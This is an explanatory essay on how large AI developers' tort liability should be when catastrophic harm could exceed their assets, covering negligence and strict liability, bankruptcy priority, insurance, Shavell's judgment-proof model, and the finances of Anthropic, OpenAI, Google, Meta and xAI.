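# How large AI liability should be when the harm could exceed what a company owns

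## What is liability, and what happens when a company cannot pay?

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Most of the rules that create it belong to tort law, which lets injured people sue whoever caused their injuries. In the United States, state judges developed most of those rules case by case. The rules apply to companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) just as they apply to trucking firms and hospitals, but the damages from an AI disaster could be far larger. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, compares such a disaster to Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and to the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. He doubts that any single AI company could cover losses that large.

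Tort law compensates people for wrongful injuries, deters conduct likely to cause them and sometimes punishes the wrongdoer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023). Compensation and deterrence matter most here, and both depend on the company's ability to pay damages. If it cannot pay in full, the victim is not fully compensated, and the threat of damages gives the company less reason to be careful.

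Suppose a firm owns property worth $10 million and causes $100 million of harm. Much the same law would apply to an AI developer that owned $100 billion in property and caused a national catastrophe with $1 trillion of harm.

### When the firm owes anything

Under negligence, a firm is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. The injured person must usually prove that the firm owed them a duty of care and breached it, that they suffered a kind of injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury. Under California's standard instruction, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the same situation.

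Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it caused whether or not it took reasonable precautions. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of rubble from a neighbour's dynamite and a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off someone's hand. Courts apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. They also apply a version of it to sellers of defective products, partly because a business can usually bear or insure against the loss more easily than the customer can.

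Suppose the firm in the example took every reasonable precaution and the accident happened anyway. Under negligence, the firm owes nothing and the victims bear the entire $100 million loss. Strict liability would make the firm owe that amount, though it could pay only a tenth of it. Negligence therefore leaves some victims uncompensated by design, however rich the company is.

Ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, according to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). Some states may come to treat AI models as products, which would bring in the stricter rules on defects. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts regard AI as socially useful (*Making companies liable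 could rein in runaway AI*, August 2026).

How much this matters depends on how widely courts define carelessness. Weil (2025) writes in *The Case for AI Liability* that when a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects courts to be similarly narrow about AI, asking whether the company used established safety techniques but not whether it was reasonable to build such a system at all. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law could reach further. He points to a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. By the same reasoning, a developer could be negligent simply for releasing a model with a large remaining risk. But drugs reach the courts with a long record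 of clinical testing, and a jury would have much less evidence for judging a new AI system.

### How much it owes

Compensatory damages are meant to return victims to the position they were in before the harm. Someone who carelessly does $3,000 of damage to a neighbour's property may have to pay the neighbour $3,000. Compensatory damages can also cover pain and suffering, which is harder to measure. In exceptional cases, courts add punitive damages to punish the defendant. The usual test is whether the defendant acted from an evil motive or with reckless indifference to the rights of others. Ramakrishnan believes that a developer would invite punitive damages if it defended the release of a dangerous model by arguing that it had no way to reduce the danger.

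The $100 million in the example is all compensatory damages. If a jury added $50 million in punitive damages, the firm would owe $150 million but have no more money to pay it.

### Why the owners do not make up the difference

Victims can seldom collect from the firm's shareholders, even wealthy ones. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many of the largest American companies, provides that stockholders are not personally liable for a corporation's debts, except through their own conduct or if the company chooses to make them liable in its charter. Under this rule, called limited liability, an investor who put $1 million into the firm can lose no more than that $1 million. The rule ordinarily protects a parent company that owns every share just as it protects an individual who owns ten.

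Under limited liability, the firm still owes the full $100 million, but its creditors cannot collect the unpaid part from its owners. Some legal scholars think injured people should be able to. Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argued in 1991 that limited liability should not apply to tort claims. *Rethinking Priority Rules in Insolvency* (Casey and Gurrea-Martinez, 2026) cites their proposal among the alternatives to changing bankruptcy law.

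### The queue for the $10 million

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages a court awards. Such a company usually ends up in bankruptcy. American law offers two routes, which the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* (2015) describes for shareholders. In Chapter 7, the company closes, and a trustee sells what it owns and distributes the money. In Chapter 11, the company keeps operating, often under the same managers, while it renegotiates its debts under court supervision. Either way, the old shares usually end up worthless because shareholders are paid last.

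Injured people are paid before shareholders but after several other groups. A secured lender, typically a bank, has a claim on particular property, such as a building or equipment, and collects the value of that property first. The U.S. Code's *Distribution of property of the estate* sets the order for paying out the rest in a liquidation. Claims with a special priority come first, including the costs of the bankruptcy itself and a limited amount of unpaid wages. The general unsecured creditors are next: suppliers with unpaid bills, holders of ordinary bonds and, in most cases, the victims. If there is too little for everyone in that class, each receives the same fraction of what they claim. Punitive damages rank lower still and are paid only from a surplus that would otherwise have gone back to the company, so the jury's extra $50 million would go unpaid here.

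The table applies these rules to the firm, leaving out wages and the costs of the proceedings. In each row, the firm's property sells for $10 million and the victims claim $100 million.

| The firm's other debts | Bank receives | Suppliers receive | Victims receive | Victims' unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | $10 million | $90 million |
| $6 million secured loan | $6 million | – | $4 million | $96 million |
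| $6 million secured loan and $20 million in unpaid bills | $6 million | $0.7 million | $3.3 million | $96.7 million |

A person with $3,000 of damage gets $300 in the first case, $120 in the second and $100 in the third. The $90 million shortfall is therefore the victims' best case, because they get less if the company has borrowed against its property or owes money to its suppliers.

The usual defence of paying the bank first is that security makes lending safer, which makes credit cheaper and lets more businesses invest. But a bank can assess the firm's risks and charge more interest or refuse the loan, while the people the firm later injures have no chance to protect themselves in this way. Casey and Gurrea-Martinez call tort victims among the clearest examples of creditors who cannot adjust their terms in advance, yet most countries treat them as ordinary unsecured creditors. A company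 can exploit this ranking. In the model in Che and Spier's *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (2008), an entrepreneur deliberately finances a risky business with secured debt to keep its assets away from the people it may injure. Vincent Buccola and Joshua Macey argue in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* (2021) that Chapter 11 predictably puts injured people behind financial lenders, which encourages firms to rely too heavily on secured debt.

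Legislatures can change the order of payment. Spain gives tort victims priority, and France pays employees ahead of secured lenders. Casey and Gurrea-Martinez would generally keep secured lenders first, since lenders who lose their place may raise their rates or demand more collateral. They see a case for moving victims up where nothing else protects them, for instance where the law does not require a risky business to carry insurance. But a higher rank helps victims little when the harm is ten times the size of the company. If the victims in the table's last row were paid first, they would gain $6.7 million and still be $90 million short.

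### Insurance and reinsurance

Money from outside the firm can narrow the gap, most commonly through liability insurance. In return for a premium, the insurer defends the firm against other people's claims and pays what the firm owes, up to a specified dollar amount, as the Utah State Bar describes it. If the firm has no other debts and holds a policy with a limit of $30 million, the victims can collect $40 million, and the shortfall falls from $90 million to $60 million. An insurer that may not want to carry the full $30 million can pass part of the risk, along with a share of the premium, to a reinsurer, which sells what the NAIC's *Investment Portfolios of Reinsurers Within the U.S. Insurance Industry* calls "insurance for insurers" (the NAIC is the association of American insurance regulators). If a reinsurer takes on $20 million of the policy, the original insurer risks only $10 million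 and can offer a larger policy than it would alone. Reinsurers such as Munich Re and Swiss Re collect premiums from many insurers in many places, so one bad year in one line of business need not ruin them. For any harm above the policy limit, victims can still collect only from what the firm owns.

### Caps and shields

In the example so far, the firm legally owes the full $100 million and fails to pay all of it only because it doesn't have enough money. A legislature can also reduce the amount the firm owes.

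A liability cap is a legal maximum on what a company must pay for an event. With a cap of $5 million, the firm in the example pays $5 million, keeps its other $5 million and stays in business, while the victims bear the remaining $95 million in losses. With a cap of $40 million and no insurance, the victims receive $10 million, the same as without a cap, because that is all the firm has. A cap reduces what victims collect only when it is lower than what the company and its insurers could have paid.

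A liability shield removes liability altogether for some harms, usually on conditions. The best-known American example is Section 230, a federal law that protects website owners from liability for what other people post on their sites. Dean Ball points out in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that it does not cover software in general. Where no statute provides a shield, ordinary tort law applies. If a shield covered the accident in the example, the firm would keep its $10 million and the victims would bear the full $100 million. A careful firm also pays nothing under negligence, but a court first examines how careful it was. A shield can protect even a careless firm if it has met the statute's conditions.

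Friedman describes a company's liability as effectively capped at its ability to pay. This cap depends on the company's finances on the day of the disaster, and it falls whenever the company pledges more of its property to a lender. By contrast, a legislature chooses the level of a statutory cap and can publish it in advance.

### Who is left with the other $90 million

After the bankruptcy, the $90 million of uncompensated harm falls first on the people who suffered it, as unpaid hospital bills, unrepaired houses and lost income. Some of them have their own insurance, which covers their losses whoever was at fault, so part of the burden moves to home and health insurers and, through premiums, to their other customers. The government may also provide relief, though it may have no legal duty to. If the victims' own insurers paid $40 million and a public relief fund paid $20 million, the households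 and businesses that were harmed would bear the remaining $30 million.

Ramakrishnan writes that in some of the scenarios that worry people about advanced AI, paying for all the harm would bankrupt even the richest developers. This raises the questions of how large a developer's liability should be relative to its finances and who should bear the harm beyond that liability. Both are best settled before such an event.

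## Why does a company take less care when the harm exceeds what it owns?

A firm that owns $10 million would lose all of it in a $10 million accident and could lose no more in a $100 million one, so it has no financial reason to work harder to prevent the larger accident. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, used this observation to build a mathematical model of how much a firm spends on safety.

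### The firm's choice and society's choice

Suppose a firm that spends x on care has an accident with probability p(x). The accident would cause harm L, and the firm has assets worth W. More care makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before.

The total cost to society is the money spent on care plus the expected harm, meaning the harm multiplied by its probability:

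x + p(x) · L

Extra care is worthwhile as long as each dollar reduces the expected harm by more than a dollar. The best level of care is therefore the point where the last dollar reduces it by exactly a dollar:

−p′(x) · L = 1

Here −p′(x) is the amount by which one more dollar lowers the probability of an accident.

Under strict liability, the firm counts only the part of the harm that it could pay for, so it minimises

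x + p(x) · min(L, W)

where min(L, W) is the smaller of the two amounts. If the firm owns less than the harm, it stops spending where −p′(x) · W = 1. A firm with $10 million that could do $100 million of harm stops when another dollar would lower the probability by one in 10 million. Society would want it to go on until another dollar lowered the probability by only one in 100 million. Since the returns to care keep falling, the firm stops too early.

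This version treats the firm as risk neutral, so it minds a 1% chance of losing $10 million as much as a certain loss of $100,000. Shavell also analyses risk-averse firms, which would pay more than $100,000 to avoid that risk. In his model, these firms take no care if they own very little, and above that level they take more care the more they own.

The limit on what a firm can lose also affects whether it enters a risky business. A risk-neutral firm goes ahead if its profit exceeds x + p(x) · W, although the activity benefits society only if the profit exceeds x + p(x) · L. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. An AI developer makes a similar decision when it chooses whether to release a system.

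### Why negligence can work better than strict liability

Suppose the $100 million accident has a 1% chance of happening this year, and an $80,000 precaution would halve that chance. Suppose also that courts consider a firm negligent if it doesn't take the precaution.

| | Expected cost without the precaution | Expected cost with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to society | $1 million | $500,000 | $500,000 |
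| Firm's payments under strict liability | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Firm's payments under negligence | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |

The precaution would save society much more than it costs. Under strict liability the firm doesn't take it, because it would spend $80,000 to save itself $50,000. Under negligence the firm does take it, because doing so removes its liability. The firm would need to own more than $16 million to take the precaution under strict liability, but only more than $8 million under negligence. Shavell credits J. S. Summers with analysing this advantage of negligence in 1983.

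Negligence still fails if the firm is poor enough. It also doesn't discourage activities that are too dangerous even when done carefully. And the example assumes that courts will demand the right precautions, which Weil doubts they will do for AI.

Shavell assumes that the cost of care doesn't reduce the money available to victims, as if care took only effort. MacMinn (2002) argues in *On the Judgment Proof Problem* that when care costs money, strict liability produces more care than negligence does. This objection is relevant to AI developers, whose safety work costs money. But Shavell thought the effect unimportant, and it is tiny when the precaution costs little compared with what the firm owns. In the example, taking the $80,000 out of the firm's $10 million changes neither decision.

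Insurance could restore the missing incentive, because an insurer that covers the full $100 million would bear the whole loss. However, a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy that much cover. If the firm skips the precaution, full cover under strict liability would cost at least $1 million a year, and nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Even a developer that wants full cover may not find it. Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock market listing that its insurance may be insufficient for a catastrophic AI incident (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

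Shavell finds that when the law requires full cover, a firm's care depends on whether the insurer can check for the precaution. If the insurer can check, it will charge the firm $500,000 less for taking the precaution, so the firm takes it. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way, and the firm takes no care at all because the insurer would pay for any harm. That may be less care than the firm would have taken uninsured.

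### Ball's $5 trillion cyberattack

Dean Ball applied the argument to AI in a 2026 passage that Baker (2026) quotes in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*. Ball imagines that Anthropic releases a model and a malicious actor uses it for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. He values Anthropic at $800 billion, so a lawsuit for the full amount would leave it deeply insolvent. Since a catastrophe may destroy the company anyway, Ball sees "little incentive" to prevent one if prevention costs money today. Ball has left the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, to build a policy team at the AI developer OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

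A $5 trillion cyberattack would be far larger than any on record. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* considers an attack that does $100 billion of damage, a fiftieth as much. Even that would require around 100 million people to lose power for about a week, roughly 10,000 times the disruption any grid cyberattack has caused so far. The coronavirus pandemic shows that losses in the trillions are possible, though from a different cause.

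Anthropic's value has also risen. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the company's stock market listing on November 19, 2026 valued it at $1.5 trillion. Ball's hypothetical damage would still be more than three times that, and victims could usually collect less than a company's market value.

### Baker's estimate of the missing incentive

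Ryan Baker, who writes the newsletter norabble, accepts Ball's reasoning but thinks the incentive can be calculated. He supposes that a $400 billion claim would bankrupt an $800 billion company, since much of its value is goodwill. Any larger claim would then have the same effect on the company. If the $5 trillion disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, avoiding it is worth $500 million to society (5 trillion ÷ 10,000). It is worth only $40 million to the company (400 billion ÷ 10,000), so the company's incentive to avoid it is $460 million too small.

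The calculation assumes that a court would certainly hold the company liable for what the attacker did. If the company had an even chance of winning the case, its $40 million incentive would fall to $20 million.

The $40 million is the most the company would pay to remove the risk entirely, and it may spend much less than that on reducing the risk. Suppose every dollar of safety spending were equally effective, so that $500 million would eliminate the risk. A company minimising its costs would then spend nothing, because each dollar would reduce its own expected loss by only eight cents. If it did spend $40 million, the risk would fall by 8%, to about 1 in 10,870. (Baker gives 1 in 9,166, which would be an increase in the risk.)

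Baker then assumes diminishing returns, which is more realistic. His results match a curve on which every $20 million of spending divides the risk by ten:

p(x) = 0.0001 × 10^(−x/20), with x in millions of dollars

On this curve the company spends $13.3 million, which reduces its own expected loss from $40 million to $8.7 million. The risk is then about 1 in 46,000, and the expected harm to society is still $108.6 million. (Baker's figure of $122 million seems to include the $13.3 million of spending.) The best amount for society would be $35.2 million, which would reduce the risk to about 1 in 576,000 and the expected harm to $8.7 million. The additional $21.9 million would prevent about $100 million of expected harm.

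These amounts depend heavily on how much safety costs. The table shows how they change when the cost of dividing the risk by ten varies and the shape of the curve stays the same.

| Cost of a tenfold cut in risk | Company spends | Society would want | Expected harm at the company's level of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million (Baker's results) | $13.3 million | $35.2 million | $109 million |
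| $40 million | $14.5 million | $58.4 million | $217 million |
| $100 million | $0 | $106 million | $500 million |

If cutting the risk tenfold costs $100 million, even the first dollar spent on safety saves the company less than a dollar, so it spends nothing.

How far the risk exceeds what society would want also depends on the shape of the curve. On Baker's curve, the company leaves a risk 12.5 times as high as society would want, which is the ratio of $5 trillion to $400 billion. If doubling the spending instead halved the risk, the company would leave a risk only about 3.5 times as high. The $500 million and $40 million figures don't depend on the curve. The finding that the company spends too little holds for any curve with smoothly diminishing returns on which the company spends something.

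Baker also considers that safety spending may be less efficient when regulators force it on a company. If every dollar beyond the first $13.3 million were half as effective, society would want about $45 million of total spending, and the remaining expected harm would be $17.4 million, twice as much as before.

Baker's calculation is for a company that pays whenever the disaster happens, as under strict liability. On his curve, a negligence rule would not make the company take the ideal amount of care either. Meeting the ideal standard would cost it $35.2 million, while ignoring the standard would cost only $22 million, made up of $13.3 million spent on care and $8.7 million of expected liability. The company would therefore choose to be negligent. It would meet the ideal standard only if it could lose about $1.84 trillion. It would meet a standard of $21 million, so a more lenient standard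 would make this company safer than the ideal one would.

### What else the people in charge stand to lose

Shavell and Baker count only the money a company could lose in court. Even on that basis, Baker's $40 million is probably too low. If a $400 billion claim bankrupts an $800 billion company, the shareholders lose the full $800 billion, including the goodwill. Avoiding the disaster is then worth $80 million to them, and the company would spend $19.3 million on care, according to Baker's curve.

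Founders and managers can lose even more, including their jobs and the company they built. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, treats firms as typically risk neutral, but a founder whose wealth is mostly in one company may be much more cautious. This caution increases safety spending, but it would have to be extreme to raise spending to the level society would want. On Baker's curve, each doubling of what the decision-makers stand to lose adds only $6 million of safety spending. To reach that level, they would have to treat losing the company as a $5 trillion loss, over six times Ball's valuation.

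In the worst disasters, the founders could die along with everyone else. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) gives two reasons why this may not stop them. The benefits they expect from going ahead can outweigh a small risk of their own death. And if a rival would release an equally dangerous system anyway, a developer gains little safety by holding back.

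Reputation matters most for accidents that a company survives. A developer whose model harms its users can lose customers as well as pay damages, so its total loss can exceed the harm it caused. A commenter on Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, argues that investors and insurers should also offer better terms to labs with a reputation for safety. This pressure works below the catastrophic level, because once a disaster has bankrupted a company, a worse reputation can't hurt it further. Trout similarly finds that market forces support liability most for small risks and for accidents involving a company's own products.

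A catastrophe would also damage the reputation of other developers. Trout compares this to Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania. A company that considers only its own losses will ignore the damage to its rivals, just as it ignores the harm it could not pay for.

### Competition and financial distress

Competition can add to the cost of safety, because customers may go to a rival if extra testing delays a product. Suppose each dollar of safety spending also costs the company a dollar in lost sales. On Baker's curve, its safety spending then falls from $13.3 million to $7.2 million, which would cancel out the effect of doubling what it stands to lose. Safety research has a further disadvantage, according to Trout, because the company pays large costs up front while much of the benefit goes to others. Andrew Leigh, an Australian politician and economist, said in a May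 2026 lecture that competitive pressures reward capability more than safety (Australian Treasury, 2026).

Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and favours insurance as a remedy, so he has an interest in finding that markets fall short without it. He also lists overconfidence among the industry's problems, and the model's result depends heavily on how accurately the company estimates the risk. If Baker's company believed the risk was 1 in 100,000 when it was 1 in 10,000, it would put its own expected loss at $4 million and spend nothing. Better research could correct the mistake, but developers do much of that research themselves. This is partly why Ramakrishnan considers liability after the event inadequate on its own, and in some respects perverse.

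Debt weakens the incentive further. If the firm with $10 million of property owes a bank $9 million, its owners have only $1 million to lose. Halving a 1% chance of disaster is then worth $5,000 to them, compared with $50,000 if the firm had no debts.

A company close to running out of money may even take risks in order to survive. Suppose a developer has a 50% chance of failing within a year. Skipping some safety tests would let it launch a product sooner and reduce that chance to 40%, but would raise the risk of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Its overall chance of surviving the year would still rise from about 50% to about 59%, so a manager who cared only about keeping the company alive would skip the tests.

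A rich developer might take a similar gamble if it believed its next system would transform the world. Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, doubts that liability would restrain such a company, because it would expect the world to change fundamentally before anyone held it to account. He accepts that these situations are a small share of plausible outcomes.

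## How much could the leading AI developers pay?

Anthropic and OpenAI sell little besides AI, so a disaster caused by one of their models would damage the only business they have. Google and Meta develop their models inside much larger companies that earn most of their money from advertising, and xAI belongs to the rocket maker SpaceX. Investors value each of these companies or its owner at more than $1 trillion. In most cases, the victims of a disaster could collect far less.

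### Cash, losses and market value

Anthropic gave detailed accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26. A company must file this prospectus, which describes its finances and risks, before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). Williams's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reports that Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only companies other than banks that held more at the end of June.

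Most of this money came from investors. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, while a funding round in May raised $65 billion. The stock market listing in November raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Under the prospectus, existing shareholders could sell some of their own shares in the listing and keep the proceeds, so $200 billion is a generous estimate of Anthropic's cash today.

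The prospectus also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but little of that was money spent. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) attributes $72.4 billion of it to an accounting charge, which arose because notes that investors could convert into Anthropic shares became more valuable as the company did. The operating loss was only $693 million. In the third quarter, the operating loss was $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026).

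OpenAI is still a private company and doesn't publish its accounts, so its figures come from leaks and press reports. Its revenue was about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) derives OpenAI's loss from figures in the *Wall Street Journal*, while the *Financial Times* put the loss at $13.5 billion. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year and another $40 billion next year, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It therefore depends on investors, who have become harder to persuade. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) describes the company's struggle to close a $20 billion funding round, already cut from $30 billion.

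Google and Meta are much less dependent on outside money. In mid-2025, Trout found that each had assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Williams's ranking implies that Google held more than $122 billion in cash in June 2026 and Meta held less. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed its shares that month.

| Developer | Cash | Revenue | Profit or loss | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
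| Anthropic | $122 billion (June 2026), plus up to $81.3 billion from its listing (November 2026) | $17.0 billion (third quarter of 2026) | $567 million operating loss (third quarter of 2026) | $1.5 trillion (November 18, 2026) |
| OpenAI | Not public | About $10 billion (third quarter of 2026) | $10.9 billion to $13.5 billion operating loss (third quarter of 2026) | $1.25 trillion (November 2026) |
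| Google | Over $122 billion (June 2026) | Hundreds of billions a year (2025) | Highly profitable (2025) | Low trillions (July 2025) |
| Meta | Under $122 billion (June 2026) | Hundreds of billions a year (2025) | Highly profitable (2025) | Low trillions (July 2025) |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Under $122 billion (June 2026) | – | – | $1.77 trillion (June 2026) |

OpenAI's market value is based on the price investors reportedly paid in a private sale (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). The other companies' market values come from the stock market.

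### Why market value overstates what victims could collect

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. The next morning they opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026). The higher price added about $500 billion to Anthropic's market value without giving the company any more money.

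Anthropic's $200 billion in cash is about 13% of its value at the listing price. A share price reflects the profits that investors expect, and a disaster would put those profits in doubt. Baker assumed that it would take a claim for half of a developer's market value to bankrupt it, which seems to overstate what Anthropic could pay.

A company in trouble can try to sell new shares, but this works only if the claims are smaller than what the company is worth. Suppose after a disaster Anthropic had $200 billion in cash and a business worth $300 billion, with no other debts. If it owed victims $125 billion, its shares would still be worth $375 billion in total, and new investors might well buy some. If it owed them $1 trillion, any new money would go to the victims, and the shares would still be worthless.

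The victims might then get the business itself, since creditors in a Chapter 11 bankruptcy often receive shares in the reorganised company instead of money. The value of these shares depends on how well the business survives the disaster. Google's search advertising could keep earning money after an accident with one of its AI models, whereas Anthropic's customers might leave at once. Usage-based sales made up 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and many customers have made no long-term commitment, according to Franzen's *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026).

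If the business closed, a trustee would sell what was left. Trout points out that an AI start-up's main assets are its algorithms, its brand and the knowledge of its staff, all of which lose value quickly when a company fails. Staff can also leave for a competitor, because California doesn't enforce noncompete agreements. The trustee might find no buyer for a model that had just caused a catastrophe, and a government might forbid anyone to run it.

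Computer chips are easier to sell, but Anthropic has bought few because it rents most of its computing power. It spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets in the first half of the year. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a debt deal of about $36 billion in which a separate company buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic failed, those chips would still belong to the other company, and its lenders would have the first claim on their value. Chips may also sell for less than they cost. The Information has reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates, and an AI disaster could reduce demand further if other developers cut back at the same time.

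### The competing claims of suppliers

Anthropic's largest obligations are its contracts for future computing power. Tully counted seven contracts worth $630 billion in the October prospectus. Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of that, or $441 billion, even if it doesn't need the capacity. By early November its total commitments had reached $895.4 billion, according to Rijo. One equipment lease will cost $125.2 billion over five years, more than the cash Anthropic held in June.

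These contracts matter because suppliers would usually share the remaining money with the victims. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that missing certain payments could put it in default on other agreements, so many suppliers might make claims at once. Suppliers might not be able to claim the full value of their contracts, since they could rent some of the capacity to other customers.

The table shows what victims would receive if Anthropic closed with $200 billion in cash, no secured debts and nothing else to sell. The middle column assumes that suppliers recover half of the $441 billion from other customers.

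| Victims' claims | No supplier claims | Suppliers claim $220 billion | Suppliers claim $441 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $125 billion | $125 billion | $72 billion | $44 billion |
| $1 trillion | $200 billion | $164 billion | $139 billion |
| $16 trillion | $200 billion | $197 billion | $195 billion |

Suppliers' claims affect how much victims receive most in the smallest of these disasters. Anthropic has enough cash to pay $125 billion, but the victims might receive only about a third of that if the company collapsed and they had to share its assets with its suppliers.

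Some suppliers are also shareholders. Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic by April 2026, according to Augment, and it sells Anthropic computing power under a ten-year commitment of more than $100 billion. If Anthropic became insolvent, Amazon would rank behind the victims as a shareholder but normally alongside them as a supplier.

### When a parent company has to pay

Google and Meta release AI models under their own names. Someone injured by one of these models could sue the same company that earns the advertising revenue, so any damages could be collected from its whole business.

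Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) describes SpaceX as the owner of xAI. Limited liability protects SpaceX's assets from claims against xAI as long as xAI remains a separate corporation.

The Supreme Court set out two exceptions in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about pollution at a chemical plant. A parent company is liable if it ran the polluting plant itself, because it is then answering for its own conduct. It can also be liable if a court disregards the legal separation between it and its subsidiary, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Courts rarely do this, typically when the parent has mixed the subsidiary's money with its own, left the subsidiary with far too little money for the risks it takes, or used it to commit fraud.

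SpaceX could be liable for harm caused by its subsidiary xAI if SpaceX's own managers ordered the release of a dangerous model, but probably not if SpaceX merely appointed xAI's directors and received its profits. A parent company can also agree to be liable by guaranteeing its subsidiary's debts. It might also pay voluntarily to protect its reputation, but victims can't count on that when the bill is large.

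Limited liability gives a wealthy group a reason to keep its riskiest work in a thinly funded subsidiary. A rule that set a developer's liability in proportion to its finances would have to specify whether to count the subsidiary's finances or the whole group's.

### Insurance and the largest settlement so far

Insurance adds little to these resources. Semafor, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that OpenAI had arranged cover for emerging AI risks through the insurance broker Aon. Sources disagreed about the amount, but the highest figure was $300 million. OpenAI currently uses up that much cash in less than three days.

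Even this cover might not pay out after a catastrophe. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid could fall under at least one of these exclusions. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for a single mistake, however many people sue. If the limit is $5 million and one data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total.

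Anthropic has already reached one settlement that its insurance didn't fully cover, according to its IPO prospectus (Sellers, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026). In September 2025 it agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, plus interest, to authors who had sued over its downloading of millions of pirated books (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*, 2025). Semafor reported that Anthropic used some of its own funds.

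The settlement was about 5% of the $32 billion Anthropic had raised from investors by then. Eight months later, the company raised twice as much in a single round. But the dispute was about Anthropic's past conduct and didn't give customers a reason to stop using the product. A catastrophe might drive customers away, which would make it much harder to raise money afterwards.

Anthropic has also promised to cover some claims against other people. Franzen reports that some agreements with outside organisations that test its models leave it with unlimited liability for specified claims by third parties. Anthropic warned investors that courts might not enforce the limits on liability in its contracts. Even if they did, a contract with a customer wouldn't normally bind a stranger whom the model had injured.

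### Trout's $20 billion test

In 2025, Trout asked whether AI developers could pay a sudden $20 billion judgment. He based the figure on roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, rather than on a particular disaster, to avoid guessing how much harm AI might do. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, appear to be in the low billions, and some companies hold several. American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in surplus, meaning money beyond what they expect to owe.

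Trout then compared $20 billion with each developer's assets, revenue and market value in mid-2025, and considered whether investors would help. He concluded that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon could almost certainly pay. (The pages he cites for their net assets list total assets, before subtracting debts, but the companies are so large that this doesn't affect his conclusion.) He thought start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt.

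Anthropic and OpenAI were harder to judge. Anthropic had about $2 billion in yearly revenue and was valued at about $60 billion, so Trout thought it could pay only if investors put in more money. OpenAI was worth $300 billion but probably didn't have $20 billion in cash. It might have raised the money, or its investors might have rushed to sell, which could have bankrupted it.

Trout considered xAI safer than the other start-ups, partly because its founder, Elon Musk, was worth about $374 billion. That reasoning is weak because Musk could choose to rescue the company, but victims couldn't ordinarily force him to. Trout also counted xAI's Colossus supercomputer, whose chips were worth roughly $4 billion, though he didn't know whether xAI owned or rented them.

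Anthropic would now pass the test easily. Its cash in June was six times the $20 billion judgment, and it has since raised much more. The result for OpenAI is still uncertain. A $20 billion judgment would equal more than five months of its current cash use, and OpenAI has been struggling to raise that amount. Trout cited a projection that OpenAI could lose as much as $14 billion in 2026, but the *Financial Times* figure for the third quarter alone is nearly that high. SpaceX now has enough money to pay such a judgment for xAI, if it chose to or a court required it to.

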